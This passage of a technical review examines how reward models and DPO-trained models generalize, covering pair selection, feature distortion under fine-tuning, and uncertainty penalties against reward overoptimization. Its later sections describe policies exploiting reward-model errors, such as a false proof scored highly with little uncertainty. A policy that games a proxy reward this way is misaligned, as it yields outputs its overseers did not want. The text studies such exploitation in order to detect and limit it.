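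*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selects its comparisons once, before training. It represents film reviews by the last-token features of GPT-2-large, chooses 175 comparisons that should minimize the average prediction error in that feature space, and then trains every parameter with DPO. This approach relies on the reviews' relative positions in feature space staying mostly the same during training.

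Selection may not help much in full training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random choice in DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, where the model being trained kept generating new responses. The paper attributes this to the variety of those responses and to how much the models had already learned in pretraining. The first explanation is consistent with linear theory, since a varied random sample may already cover the feature space nearly as well as the best design.

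But the method in that test chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by their reward margin. Shen and colleagues had found that selecting by predicted evenness or by gap did worse than D-optimal design on fixed embeddings, so the negative result does not rule out a benefit from D-optimal design. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), D-optimal design is a particularly popular basis for choosing comparisons, and other researchers have adapted it to DPO with worst-case guarantees. It is still unclear whether its advantage holds in a reward model with a trained backbone. A convincing test would compare it with random selection on the same candidates, once with the backbone frozen and once with full fine-tuning.

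### Standard and implicit reward models

Training an implicit reward model is the same as running DPO. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned implicit and standard reward models from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two types did about equally well, with the standard model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the standard model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit model was about 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

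Razin and colleagues explain this kind of gap with an analysis that keeps the features fixed throughout. Their theorem that implicit models score 50% on unseen tokens also requires one-token responses, and the 50% comes from ties. With a frozen backbone, an implicit model trains only the output matrix, which has a row U_v for each token v. Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" means raising

log π(Yes) − log π(No) = (U_Yes − U_No)·h,

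where h is the feature vector of the prompt. Only two rows appear in this expression, so only those two rows change. The rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" then shift by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at zero. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right.

A trainable backbone can break the tie. The gradient with respect to h points along U_Yes − U_No. If training moves h in roughly that direction, the gap between "Sure" and "Nope" changes by an amount proportional to (U_Sure − U_Nope)·(U_Yes − U_No), which is positive if words with similar meanings have similar rows. So for one-token responses, the missing term should help the implicit model.

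Longer responses add an opposing effect. Each token in a training response influences each token in the other response, and the influence can be negative when the tokens differ but each would be likely in the other's position. If "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 0.4 in both positions, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other words, the coefficient is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48. Raising the reward of one word therefore tends to lower that of the other. In the paraphrase test from the first section, fully trained implicit models ranked nearly every pair backwards, so any help from the backbone must have been weaker than effects like this one.

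That test was too easy to be very informative about size for the standard models. The maximum-margin separator in the theorem already ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others, so a fully trained model had almost no room to improve.

Razin and colleagues also trained every parameter of six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. They used UltraFeedback, which contains chat comparisons, and RewardMATH, which contains solutions to math problems. The table gives average pairwise accuracy.

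| Training data | Test data | Standard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

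In both settings the standard model handled a change of wording better, as the fixed-feature analysis predicts. Its advantage ranged from 6 to 47 points. The implicit model's accuracy of 51.5% is close to the 50% the theorem predicts, but this may be a coincidence, because the theorem covers only tokens that never occur in the training data, and real solutions share many tokens with that data.

The implicit model's ten-point lead on mathematics and code after training on chat is harder to explain. Razin and colleagues had expected the standard model to lose its advantage when the subject changed, but their analysis gives no reason for it to fall behind, and they suggest that other factors are involved. The lead of more than ten points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs contrasts with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on held-out data, so the details of training probably matter a good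 deal.

A competing explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses, which may be harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. It can separate right from wrong responses by a margin δ without increasing the total probability of the right ones by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), where β is here the scaling constant of the implicit reward. The right responses can therefore remain very unlikely if they started that way.

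Pythia-1B was then trained to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the standard model, yet it produced no correct routes. This result makes the competing explanation less likely and leaves the fixed-feature account as the best available explanation of what happens when the wording changes.

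### Which preferences a model learns first

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, study how fast DPO learns different preferences. The model is shown a statement and asked whether it would say it. For each of several personality traits or beliefs, it should answer "Yes" to statements that fit and "No" to those that don't. The proofs assume that the features are fixed and only the output matrix is trained. Since there are only two answers, this amounts to logistic regression on the statement's features.

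The theory's predictions depend on the distance between the average features of the two kinds of statement, which Im and Li call distinguishability. At the start, the model gives every correct answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so all statements have equal weight in the first update to U_Yes − U_No. That update is therefore proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two averages. The average score gap it creates is proportional to the squared length of μ₊ − μ₋, so if the averages are twice as far apart, the gap initially grows four times as fast.

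The theorem on weight change gives only an upper limit, and a high limit does not guarantee fast learning. A separate theorem partly addresses this by showing that, if the features vary little within each group, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns toward the direction of μ₊ − μ₋ at a rate at least proportional to the distance, for a limited number of steps.

The theory also predicts that when a model learns several behaviors together, the first update follows the average of their μ₊ − μ₋ vectors, and each behavior initially improves in proportion to the inner product of its own vector with that average. Suppose one behavior has the vector (4, 0) and another has (0, 1). The average is (2, 0.5), and the inner products are 8 and 0.5, so the first behavior initially improves 16 times as fast. If the second vector were (−1, 0), the average would be (1.5, 0) and the second behavior's inner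 product would be −1.5, so the model would at first get worse at that behavior.

When Im and Li trained only the output matrix of Llama-2-7B, the loss on five behaviors fell in the predicted order. They then fine-tuned every parameter for one pass over the data, using the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. The model still learned the more distinguishable behaviors faster, on both training and test statements. In joint training, it learned two behaviors with very different predicted speeds at clearly different rates, and two with similar predicted speeds at similar rates. Mistral-7B showed a similar ordering. Five behaviors is a small sample, but a random ordering would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the prediction.

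The learning speeds themselves should not carry over, because full fine-tuning changed the features. Statements that called for "Yes" were generally further from those that called for "No", and each group was more tightly clustered. Because the distance between the groups grows during training, a calculation based on the original distance will tend to underestimate how fast the model learns later.

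Im and Li predicted that if training has moved the two groups apart, the trained model should learn the opposite preferences faster than the original model would. They trained both models on reversed labels, and the loss fell much faster for the model that had already been through DPO. In this experiment, linear theory worked again once they applied it to the new features, but it did not predict how the features would change.

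### Direction and size

The table shows whether each prediction transferred to a trained backbone in direction and in size.

| Prediction | Frozen language model | Trained language model | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sparsity penalty on the head raises accuracy | At least 3 points | 0.8 to 1.3 points, at the best of 13 strengths | Probably holds | Not predicted, since k has no fixed value |
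| Selecting pairs by Fisher information saves labels | Best of eight methods, with a small trained network on top | Unclear; a different selection method barely beat random choice in DPO | Unknown | Unknown |
| Standard reward models handle new wording better than implicit ones | Proved for one-token responses | Ahead by 6 points in chat and 47 in mathematics | Holds | Not predicted |
| Models learn more distinguishable preferences faster | Five behaviors in the predicted order | Same order in Llama-2-7B, similar in Mistral-7B | Holds | Not predicted, since the features move apart |

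## Behaviour on new data and under optimization

Reinforcement learning changes the responses that a reward model has to score, because the policy moves toward whatever scores highest, so accuracy on familiar comparisons is not enough. In linear theory, the remedy for responses that the comparisons barely cover is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from their scores. But training the backbone can damage features that would have been useful on new data, and it changes the features used to compute the penalty.

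### How training distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the damage with a two-layer model in which both layers are linear. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input vector x into a few features, and the head is a vector v, so the score is v·Bx. The true score has the same form, and pretraining has already brought B close to the right matrix. Under squared-error loss, each training input x changes B in proportion to

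(true score − predicted score) × v xᵀ.

For an input u perpendicular to every training input, xᵀu is zero, so this change leaves the features Bu as they were after pretraining, while the features of the training inputs move. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the difference between the two responses' inputs takes the place of x, so the features stay fixed along any direction in which no training pair differs.

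The problem arises because the same head applies to both the features that moved and those that did not. Suppose the input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the true score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a head of v = 2 gives the true score. The training pairs differ only in x₁, and there are enough of them to fix vb₁ at 2. With a frozen backbone, the only solution is v = 2. Full fine-tuning can also change b₁, and v² − b₁² then stays constant, as in the earlier model with two weights, so the result depends on the head's initial value.

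| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ | Score per unit of x₁ | Score per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.91 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.91 |

All four models fit the training pairs equally well, but only the one whose head started at 2 scores x₂ correctly. Fitting the head before unfreezing the backbone solves the problem here, because a linear-head fit also gives 2. Early stopping doesn't solve it, because if the head starts at zero, x₂ gets the right weight only once v reaches 2, and by then b₁ would be 2.24 and the weight on x₁ would be 4.47. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are good and the head starts out wrong, full fine-tuning has some error outside the span of the training data throughout training.

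The size of the effect depends on the scale of the initial weights. If b₁ and b₂ start at 10 and the head at zero, the head ends at about 0.2 and the weight on x₂ is 1.9996. Nearly all the learning then happens in the head, so a linear-head analysis is accurate even for the untrained direction.

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training data. For example, they trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs and paintings.

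| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head, frozen backbone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Even when the researchers used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a linear head on the frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were worse or the new images closely resembled the training images.

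The feature measurements fit the theory less well. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. In a deep network, nearly all inputs share weights, so fine-tuning moves the features of nearly all inputs to some degree.

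### Reward models on unfamiliar preference datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, looked for a similar problem in reward models. They trained a small teacher model on the true labels for half of a preference dataset, used it to estimate preference probabilities for the other half, and trained a larger student model on those estimates. This imitates a situation in which people cannot reliably judge a stronger model's output. The students were 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models trained with LoRA, and their teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

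Three of the datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback), and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student was trained on one dataset and then tested on all three in its group.

Le and colleagues add a penalty to the preference loss to preserve the pretrained features. They run a frozen copy of the original model on the same responses and penalize the mean squared difference between the two models' last-layer hidden states, averaged over the response tokens. This "anchoring" penalty has the same aim as Yang and colleagues' text-generation regularizer but acts on the features directly.

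The table shows results for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, as gains over its teacher in percentage points of pairwise accuracy.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Three quarters of the ordinary update | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Smaller LoRA matrices (rank 8 instead of 16) | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
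| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Anchored hidden states | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every form of regularization improved the model's results on the two unfamiliar datasets, which supports the idea that ordinary training went too far. Anchoring did best on Anthropic Helpful by a wide margin, while the weight penalty did best on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues also tried stronger anchoring penalties, which kept the features closer to the originals but gave lower accuracy, so some change to the features was useful.

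The gain of 8.19 points comes from the most favorable case. Over all 24 combinations of student, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset, anchoring beat ordinary training by 0.9 points on average, and it did worse in about a quarter of them. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring, but only 0.04 below without it. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer did not fix this. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful gained 2.08 points on HelpSteer3 with anchoring and 4.59 without.

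Poor labels are part of the explanation. The Llama student reached 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful with ordinary training and 61.2% with anchoring, but a model trained on the true HelpSteer3 labels reached 61.0%. Anchoring may therefore help mainly by keeping the student from learning its teacher's mistakes. On average, a model trained on true labels from another dataset still scored 5.2 points below one trained on true labels from the test dataset. Using the teacher's labels instead lowered the average score by a further 1.15 points with ordinary training and 0.23 with anchoring.

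The bad labels seemed to affect the features as well as the head. When Le and colleagues froze the ordinary student's backbone and fitted a new linear head to true HelpSteer3 labels, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was still 55.1%. The same procedure on the anchored student gave 60.0%. Fitting a linear head on the original backbone would show whether training had improved either student's features.

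Le and colleagues caution that their results do not show that drift in the features is the only cause of failure. The datasets also differ in their prompts, response styles and labeling rules. For example, preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

Their experiment with smaller updates also indicates, indirectly, that the students had probably left the lazy regime. If scores were linear in the weights, then partway through the update every score gap would be a weighted average of its starting and final values. The Llama student scored 75.4% on HelpSteer3 after three quarters of the update and 75.7% after all of it, so under linearity the starting gaps would have to be small. If those gaps are treated as random noise, half of the update should still give roughly 73%, but it gave 56.8%. The Qwen student's accuracy also collapsed at half the update, while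 the Llama student trained on RAIL kept 85% at half and collapsed at a quarter. These drops are too sudden for a model that is linear in its weights.

### When feature vectors grow unevenly

A different change in the features may explain why some reward models fail under optimization. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) write the score as the product of the head's length, the feature vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. After ordinary Bradley–Terry training, the head's length was still close to its starting value of 1, but the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses had grown, much more for some pairs than for others. The backbone had widened the score gaps by enlarging these differences, whereas a model that trains only a linear head can widen them only by making the head longer or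 better aligned.

Hong and colleagues consider the uneven lengths the main source of overoptimization, by which they mean that a reward model's accuracy improves on data like its training data but stalls or falls on other data. As a remedy, they add the square of each batch's average score to the loss. The Bradley–Terry loss alone does not constrain this average.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, with labels from an existing reward model as the gold standard. Tests covered new prompts, responses from language models absent from the training data, and both together. New response styles were harder than new prompts. One ordinary model's rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts, but fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from unfamiliar models. The penalty gave the best agreement with the gold standard in every test and kept feature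 lengths more even.

The penalty also helped in reinforcement learning. With an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's gold score stopped improving about halfway through training, but it kept rising with the penalized reward model.

The penalty's benefits are less clear in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and a better dataset. On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

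The derivative of a squared average is the same for every score in the batch, so the penalty does not push back hardest on extreme scores, which is how Hong and colleagues explain why it works. It may limit feature lengths indirectly, since a large average score requires long feature vectors when the head has length 1. Their comparisons with other losses give the theory mixed support. A loss that widens score gaps did worse than ordinary training, as predicted, but so did one that divides out the size of the scores. Uneven feature lengths clearly accompany poor generalization in these models, but they may not be the main cause.

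### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the linear theory's pessimism to a reward model whose backbone has already been trained. For a response with last-layer features φ, they define the uncertainty as

U = b √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = λI + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over all training responses.

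Here b sets the overall scale, and λ is a small positive number that keeps M invertible. Suppose that λ is 1 and that each of 1,000 training responses has a value of 2 along some direction. A new response with a value of 2 along that direction, and zero elsewhere, has an uncertainty of 0.03b. If the training responses had no component along that direction, the uncertainty would be 2b. The calculation takes little computation because a developer can invert M once and reuse the result for every response.

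The formula resembles the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues, but M adds up individual responses, whereas the coverage factor uses the differences between paired responses. In a case like the earlier politeness example, where the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons do not constrain the weight on politeness. If politeness varies from prompt to prompt, it will still look well covered in M, so U can be far too low.

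U also doubles when a feature vector doubles in length. If Hong and colleagues are right that ordinary training lengthens some feature vectors much more than others, U will partly measure length. Length could be a useful signal if long vectors often receive inflated scores, but it is different from distance to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues derive their formula for an infinitely wide network with a positive definite tangent kernel, and cite Malladi and colleagues to support these assumptions. But Malladi and colleagues found kernel behavior in only some tasks and did not test reward models. The last-layer features are also only part of the gradients that matter in the lazy regime, and the theorem accounts for the rest with an added constant.

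Despite these gaps, U tracked overoptimization in their experiments. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the gold rewards, and a 7-billion-parameter one served as the proxy. As reinforcement learning drove the proxy reward above the gold reward, U also rose, both on Anthropic's chat data and on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. However, both quantities tend to rise during training, so this shared trend may explain part of the correlation. A stricter test would be whether U can pick out the overrated responses among those from a single training step.

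One can subtract U from each response's reward, but Zhang and colleagues prefer a penalty on the policy as a whole. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the head that is worst for the policy among all heads consistent with the data. The resulting penalty is

b √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose two equally common responses lie in opposite directions from the reference average, both poorly covered. Each would receive a large penalty of its own, but no single error in the head can overrate both, so their average gets none.

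The table shows how often judges preferred one policy's responses to another's with a reward model trained on human preferences. The judging combined GPT-4 with human labels. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Opponent | Anthropic chat: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| U subtracted from each response | No penalty | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| U subtracted from each response | Ensemble of three 3B models | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
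| AdvPO | No penalty | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO | No penalty, but with reference responses | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO | Ensemble of three 3B models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

The uncertainty methods came out ahead in every row, but the reference responses account for much of AdvPO's success. On TL;DR, its lead over ordinary training shrinks from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also uses reference responses. Judging by the percentages, each row is probably based on about 200 comparisons for the chat data and 100 for TL;DR. If so, the smallest lead, 6.5 points, could easily be due to chance.

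### Comparison with ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. On TL;DR, an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models signaled overoptimization less reliably than U computed from one 7-billion-parameter model, and using five models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models captured preferences less well. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of methods with similar memory needs, but not of U and ensemble disagreement as measures of uncertainty.

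An ensemble adds little for a linear head. The loss is convex, so members that start from different random weights reach the same best fit if they train on the same data for long enough. Their predictions differ only if they train on different samples or if something ties them to their different starting points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, trains ensembles of small networks on a shared embedding and penalizes each member for moving away from its starting weights. The members therefore keep their initial disagreements where the data provide little information. A linear version of such an ensemble would measure roughly what U measures but require more computation.

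Ensemble members with separately trained backbones can also disagree about the features, and U cannot capture that disagreement. But the members are not fully independent if they all start from the same pretrained model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that ensemble members can share failures. If every member overrates the same bad response, their agreement makes the response look safe.

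Hahami and colleagues also connect the usual ways of combining an ensemble. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability toward the lower scores but pays for each shift. The reward that remains is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the members' scores r, and β sets the price. This equals the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

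The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate when the ensemble has few members. Suppose four members give a response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −13.8 |

At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a reward far below every member's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five scores, with a typical relative error of about 71% even when the scores are Gaussian.

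A Bayesian treatment of the last layer avoids this problem because it gives each reward a Gaussian distribution directly. Hahami and colleagues propose using the weight of the penalty for leaving the original policy as β, so developers have no extra setting to tune. This makes calibration essential, since doubling the estimated standard deviation quadruples the penalty for uncertainty. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test the formula in reinforcement learning.

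*RewardUQ* compares ensembles and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration. Model size and starting weights made the most difference, and most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modeling. Good features therefore seem to matter more than the choice of uncertainty method, although these measurements do not show which method best prevents overoptimization.

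### Unfamiliar responses with familiar features

Last-layer uncertainty stays low for an unfamiliar response that the backbone maps onto familiar features. U depends on the response only through φ, so two responses with the same φ have the same uncertainty and the same score. If a convincing but false proof has nearly the same features as a correct one, and the training data include many proofs with such features, the false proof gets a high score and almost no uncertainty penalty.

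Zhang and colleagues leave the constant in their theorem out of U because it is the same for every response. But the constant is only an upper limit on the error that U does not cover. That error can be zero for one response and large for another, and optimizing a policy will tend to lead it to responses where the error is large and positive.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated this failure, known as feature collapse, in image classifiers. They put a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as features move away from the training data, on top of a deep network. The network learned to classify ordinary objects and then saw photographs of house numbers. In one version, the uncertainty was higher for a random house number than for a random familiar image only 49.8% of the time, no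 better than chance, although the network classified familiar images with 93.6% accuracy.

The figure rose to 95.9% with a constraint that made distances between features roughly preserve distances between inputs. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole increase. A second method reached 87.6% without the constraint, so the severity of the problem varies by method.

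Their training objective contains a term that pushes features together. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such term, but it also does nothing to keep the features of unfamiliar responses apart from those of familiar ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this as a general problem for discriminative models, which can discard any information that does not help on the training data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to the tendency of classifiers to give inputs of the same class nearly identical features. Reward models have no classes, so it is unclear how far their features collapse in this way.

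A developer could check for collapse by collecting responses that a policy found by exploiting the reward model and comparing their U values with those of ordinary responses. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses a similar test for images, based on the density of training features around each input. If the two sets of values do not overlap, there is no collapse between them. If they overlap, repeating the test with the original backbone would help show whether preference training caused the overlap.

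The two-part example from the start of this section shows what else could help. When the head starts at zero, training ends with v = 1.25, b₁ = 1.6 and b₂ = 1. Response A has inputs (1, 0) and response B has inputs (0, 1.6). Both have a feature value of 1.6 and a score of 2, so U is the same for both. If the training data are plentiful, U is small even though B's true score is 3.2.

The gradients of the score with respect to v, b₁ and b₂ are (1.6, 1.25, 0) for A and (1.6, 0, 2) for B. No training pair differs in x₂, so the comparisons give no information about the third entry. A coverage factor computed from differences in these gradients would therefore flag the comparison between A and B. For a real reward model, this calculation would need some compression, such as the random projection described earlier. It would also miss any difference between responses that affects neither the score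 nor its gradients.

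## What the last layer of trained reward models shows

A reward model with a linear head is linear in its last-layer features by construction, however it was trained. Finding this linearity in a trained model is therefore no evidence that its training followed linear theory. In the previous section's two-part example, even the models that scored the untrained part of the input wrongly were exactly linear in their final feature.

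A weaker claim could still be true, namely that linear theory describes how well a head fits the features, and how many labels that takes, once training has fixed them. The two-stage theory of Higuchi and colleagues has this form. Looking at the last layer alone is not enough to test the claim in real reward models.

### Tracing a score back through the layers

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, and the head reads the final total. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library that uses this to split a score into contributions:

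score = w·(input embedding) + Σ [ w·(attention output) + w·(MLP output) ] + constant,

where the sum runs over the layers. (The final normalization divides the stream by its overall size, so the split is exact only if that size counts as a fixed number for each response.)

The library can also apply w to the running total after each layer, which shows where the score gap between two responses builds up. Nadaf did this for about 695 pairs from RewardBench and recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value. In a Skywork reward model with a single score, this happened on average 90% to 93% of the way through the network, depending on the category. In ArmoRM, which has 19 heads, it happened at 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

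Training fits w to the last layer, so a late build-up can occur even if an earlier layer holds the same information in a different direction. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, heads fitted to earlier layers did better than heads fitted to the last one.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM by taking the backbone from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, freezing it, and fitting 19 heads by linear regression. Because the multi-objective stage never changed the backbone, Nadaf's interpretation of ArmoRM's earlier and more variable build-up as a sign of its multi-objective design is doubtful.

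The measurement may explain part of the difference. By default, the library averages ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors, whereas the model weights its heads differently for each prompt. Final gaps along the average direction are small, so a chance fluctuation in an early layer could easily pass the halfway mark. Correctness has the smallest average gap of the four categories and the earliest and most variable build-up.

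### Contributions and effects

A component's contribution to the score need not match its effect on the score. To measure effects, Nadaf ran each model on the preferred response but replaced one component's output with that component's output for the rejected response. On a helpfulness pair, the last MLP made the largest contribution to Skywork's score, 5.6 points, but replacing the first MLP's output had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Across only three pairs per model, the rank correlation between contributions and effects averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

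The 30.3-point effect is nearly five times Skywork's average score gap on helpfulness pairs, so replacing the first MLP's output may have put the network into a state that neither response would produce.

According to Nadaf, late MLPs had almost no effect because parallel paths compensate for them. This explanation cannot apply to the last MLP, since only the normalization and the head come after it. Replacing its output should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The effect may have been small because the last MLP contributes about the same to both, in which case its contribution cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Or, if the responses differed in length, the replacement may have missed the last token. Either way, the split describes the final sum accurately but does not identify which parts of the backbone produced the features.

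### Tests that a linear head passes automatically

Nadaf also used pairs of contrasting responses to look for directions that represent concepts. Adding a multiple of each direction to Skywork's residual stream changed the score almost exactly in proportion to the multiple. The table gives the cosine between each direction and the head, and the change in score per unit added.

| Concept | Cosine with head | Change in score | Ratio |
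|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Adding α times any vector v to the final features changes the score by α(w·v), even if v is random. The nearly constant ratio is therefore what one would expect if the vectors were added at or near the last layer. Nadaf takes the straight line for agreement as a strong sign that the model represents the concept linearly, but the test adds little to the evidence from the cosines.

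The cosines carry some information, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. But confidence and hedging are nearly opposite qualities, and both directions have positive cosines with the head, so the six directions probably share something that their names do not describe.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, can mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ArmoRM's final features to predict whether one of its heads scores a response above the median. The head's score is an exact linear function of those features, so with enough data the probe must succeed. If the researcher first compresses the features, the probe can be less accurate. On Gaussian data, it is right 75% of the time if the compressed features keep half of the variance in the head's score, and 92% of the time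 if they keep 94%. Accuracies in this range show only that the compressed features retain much of the score.

Such a probe also can't show that the head predicts human preferences. ArmoRM's heads predict particular ratings from particular datasets. Five concern code, including its style and readability, and there is no reason these should predict which chat response people prefer. Two heads are called helpfulness, one fitted to ratings by human annotators and the other to ratings by GPT-4. No head is called harmlessness, and the closest is fitted to safe-or-unsafe labels. A test of an individual head has to use the ratings or labels that head was fitted to, or it may test for something the head wasn't trained to predict.

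Even a head with the right label may also measure other qualities. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* tested this by having a language model make 200 responses less clear, with humans checking the changes. The clarity score fell by 0.93 on a five-point scale, and the compliance score, which is supposed to measure whether a response follows instructions, fell by 0.86.

### Refitting heads on an adapted backbone

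Freezing an adapted backbone and then fitting new heads comes closer to testing the conditional claim. ArmoRM, which was built this way, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. A small network sets the weights of its 19 heads from the prompt alone, so for any one prompt the score is still linear in the response's features, although the combined head differs between prompts.

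This gain suggests that the original head did not use some of the useful information in the features. But ArmoRM was also trained on several hundred thousand ratings and further preference data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from refitting.

Policy training results also suggest that a scalar score leaves out useful information. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) adjusted each response's reward toward the rewards of responses with similar reward-model features. With Qwen2.5-7B and the GRPO algorithm, this raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 51.5% to 57.8%. Assigning the features to the wrong responses made the policy worse than ordinary training did, so the benefit depended on the features and not just on smoothing the rewards.

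In ordinary linear regression on d Gaussian features, fitting to only n examples adds a squared error of d/(n − d − 1) times the variance of the label noise. ArmoRM has 4,096 features, so the extra error should be 1.7% of that variance for a head fitted to 240,000 examples and 46% for one fitted to 13,000. ArmoRM could be used to test this prediction, but Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the combined score, so their results don't show whether the heads with less data are less reliable.

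*Multi-Head ProbeRM* provides a better comparison because it includes heads fitted to the pretrained backbone. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Backbone | Head | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted with LoRA | Original scalar head | 61.25% | 62.46% |
| Pretrained | Five new heads | 64.68% | 66.00% |
| Adapted with LoRA | One new head | 65.85% | 66.98% |
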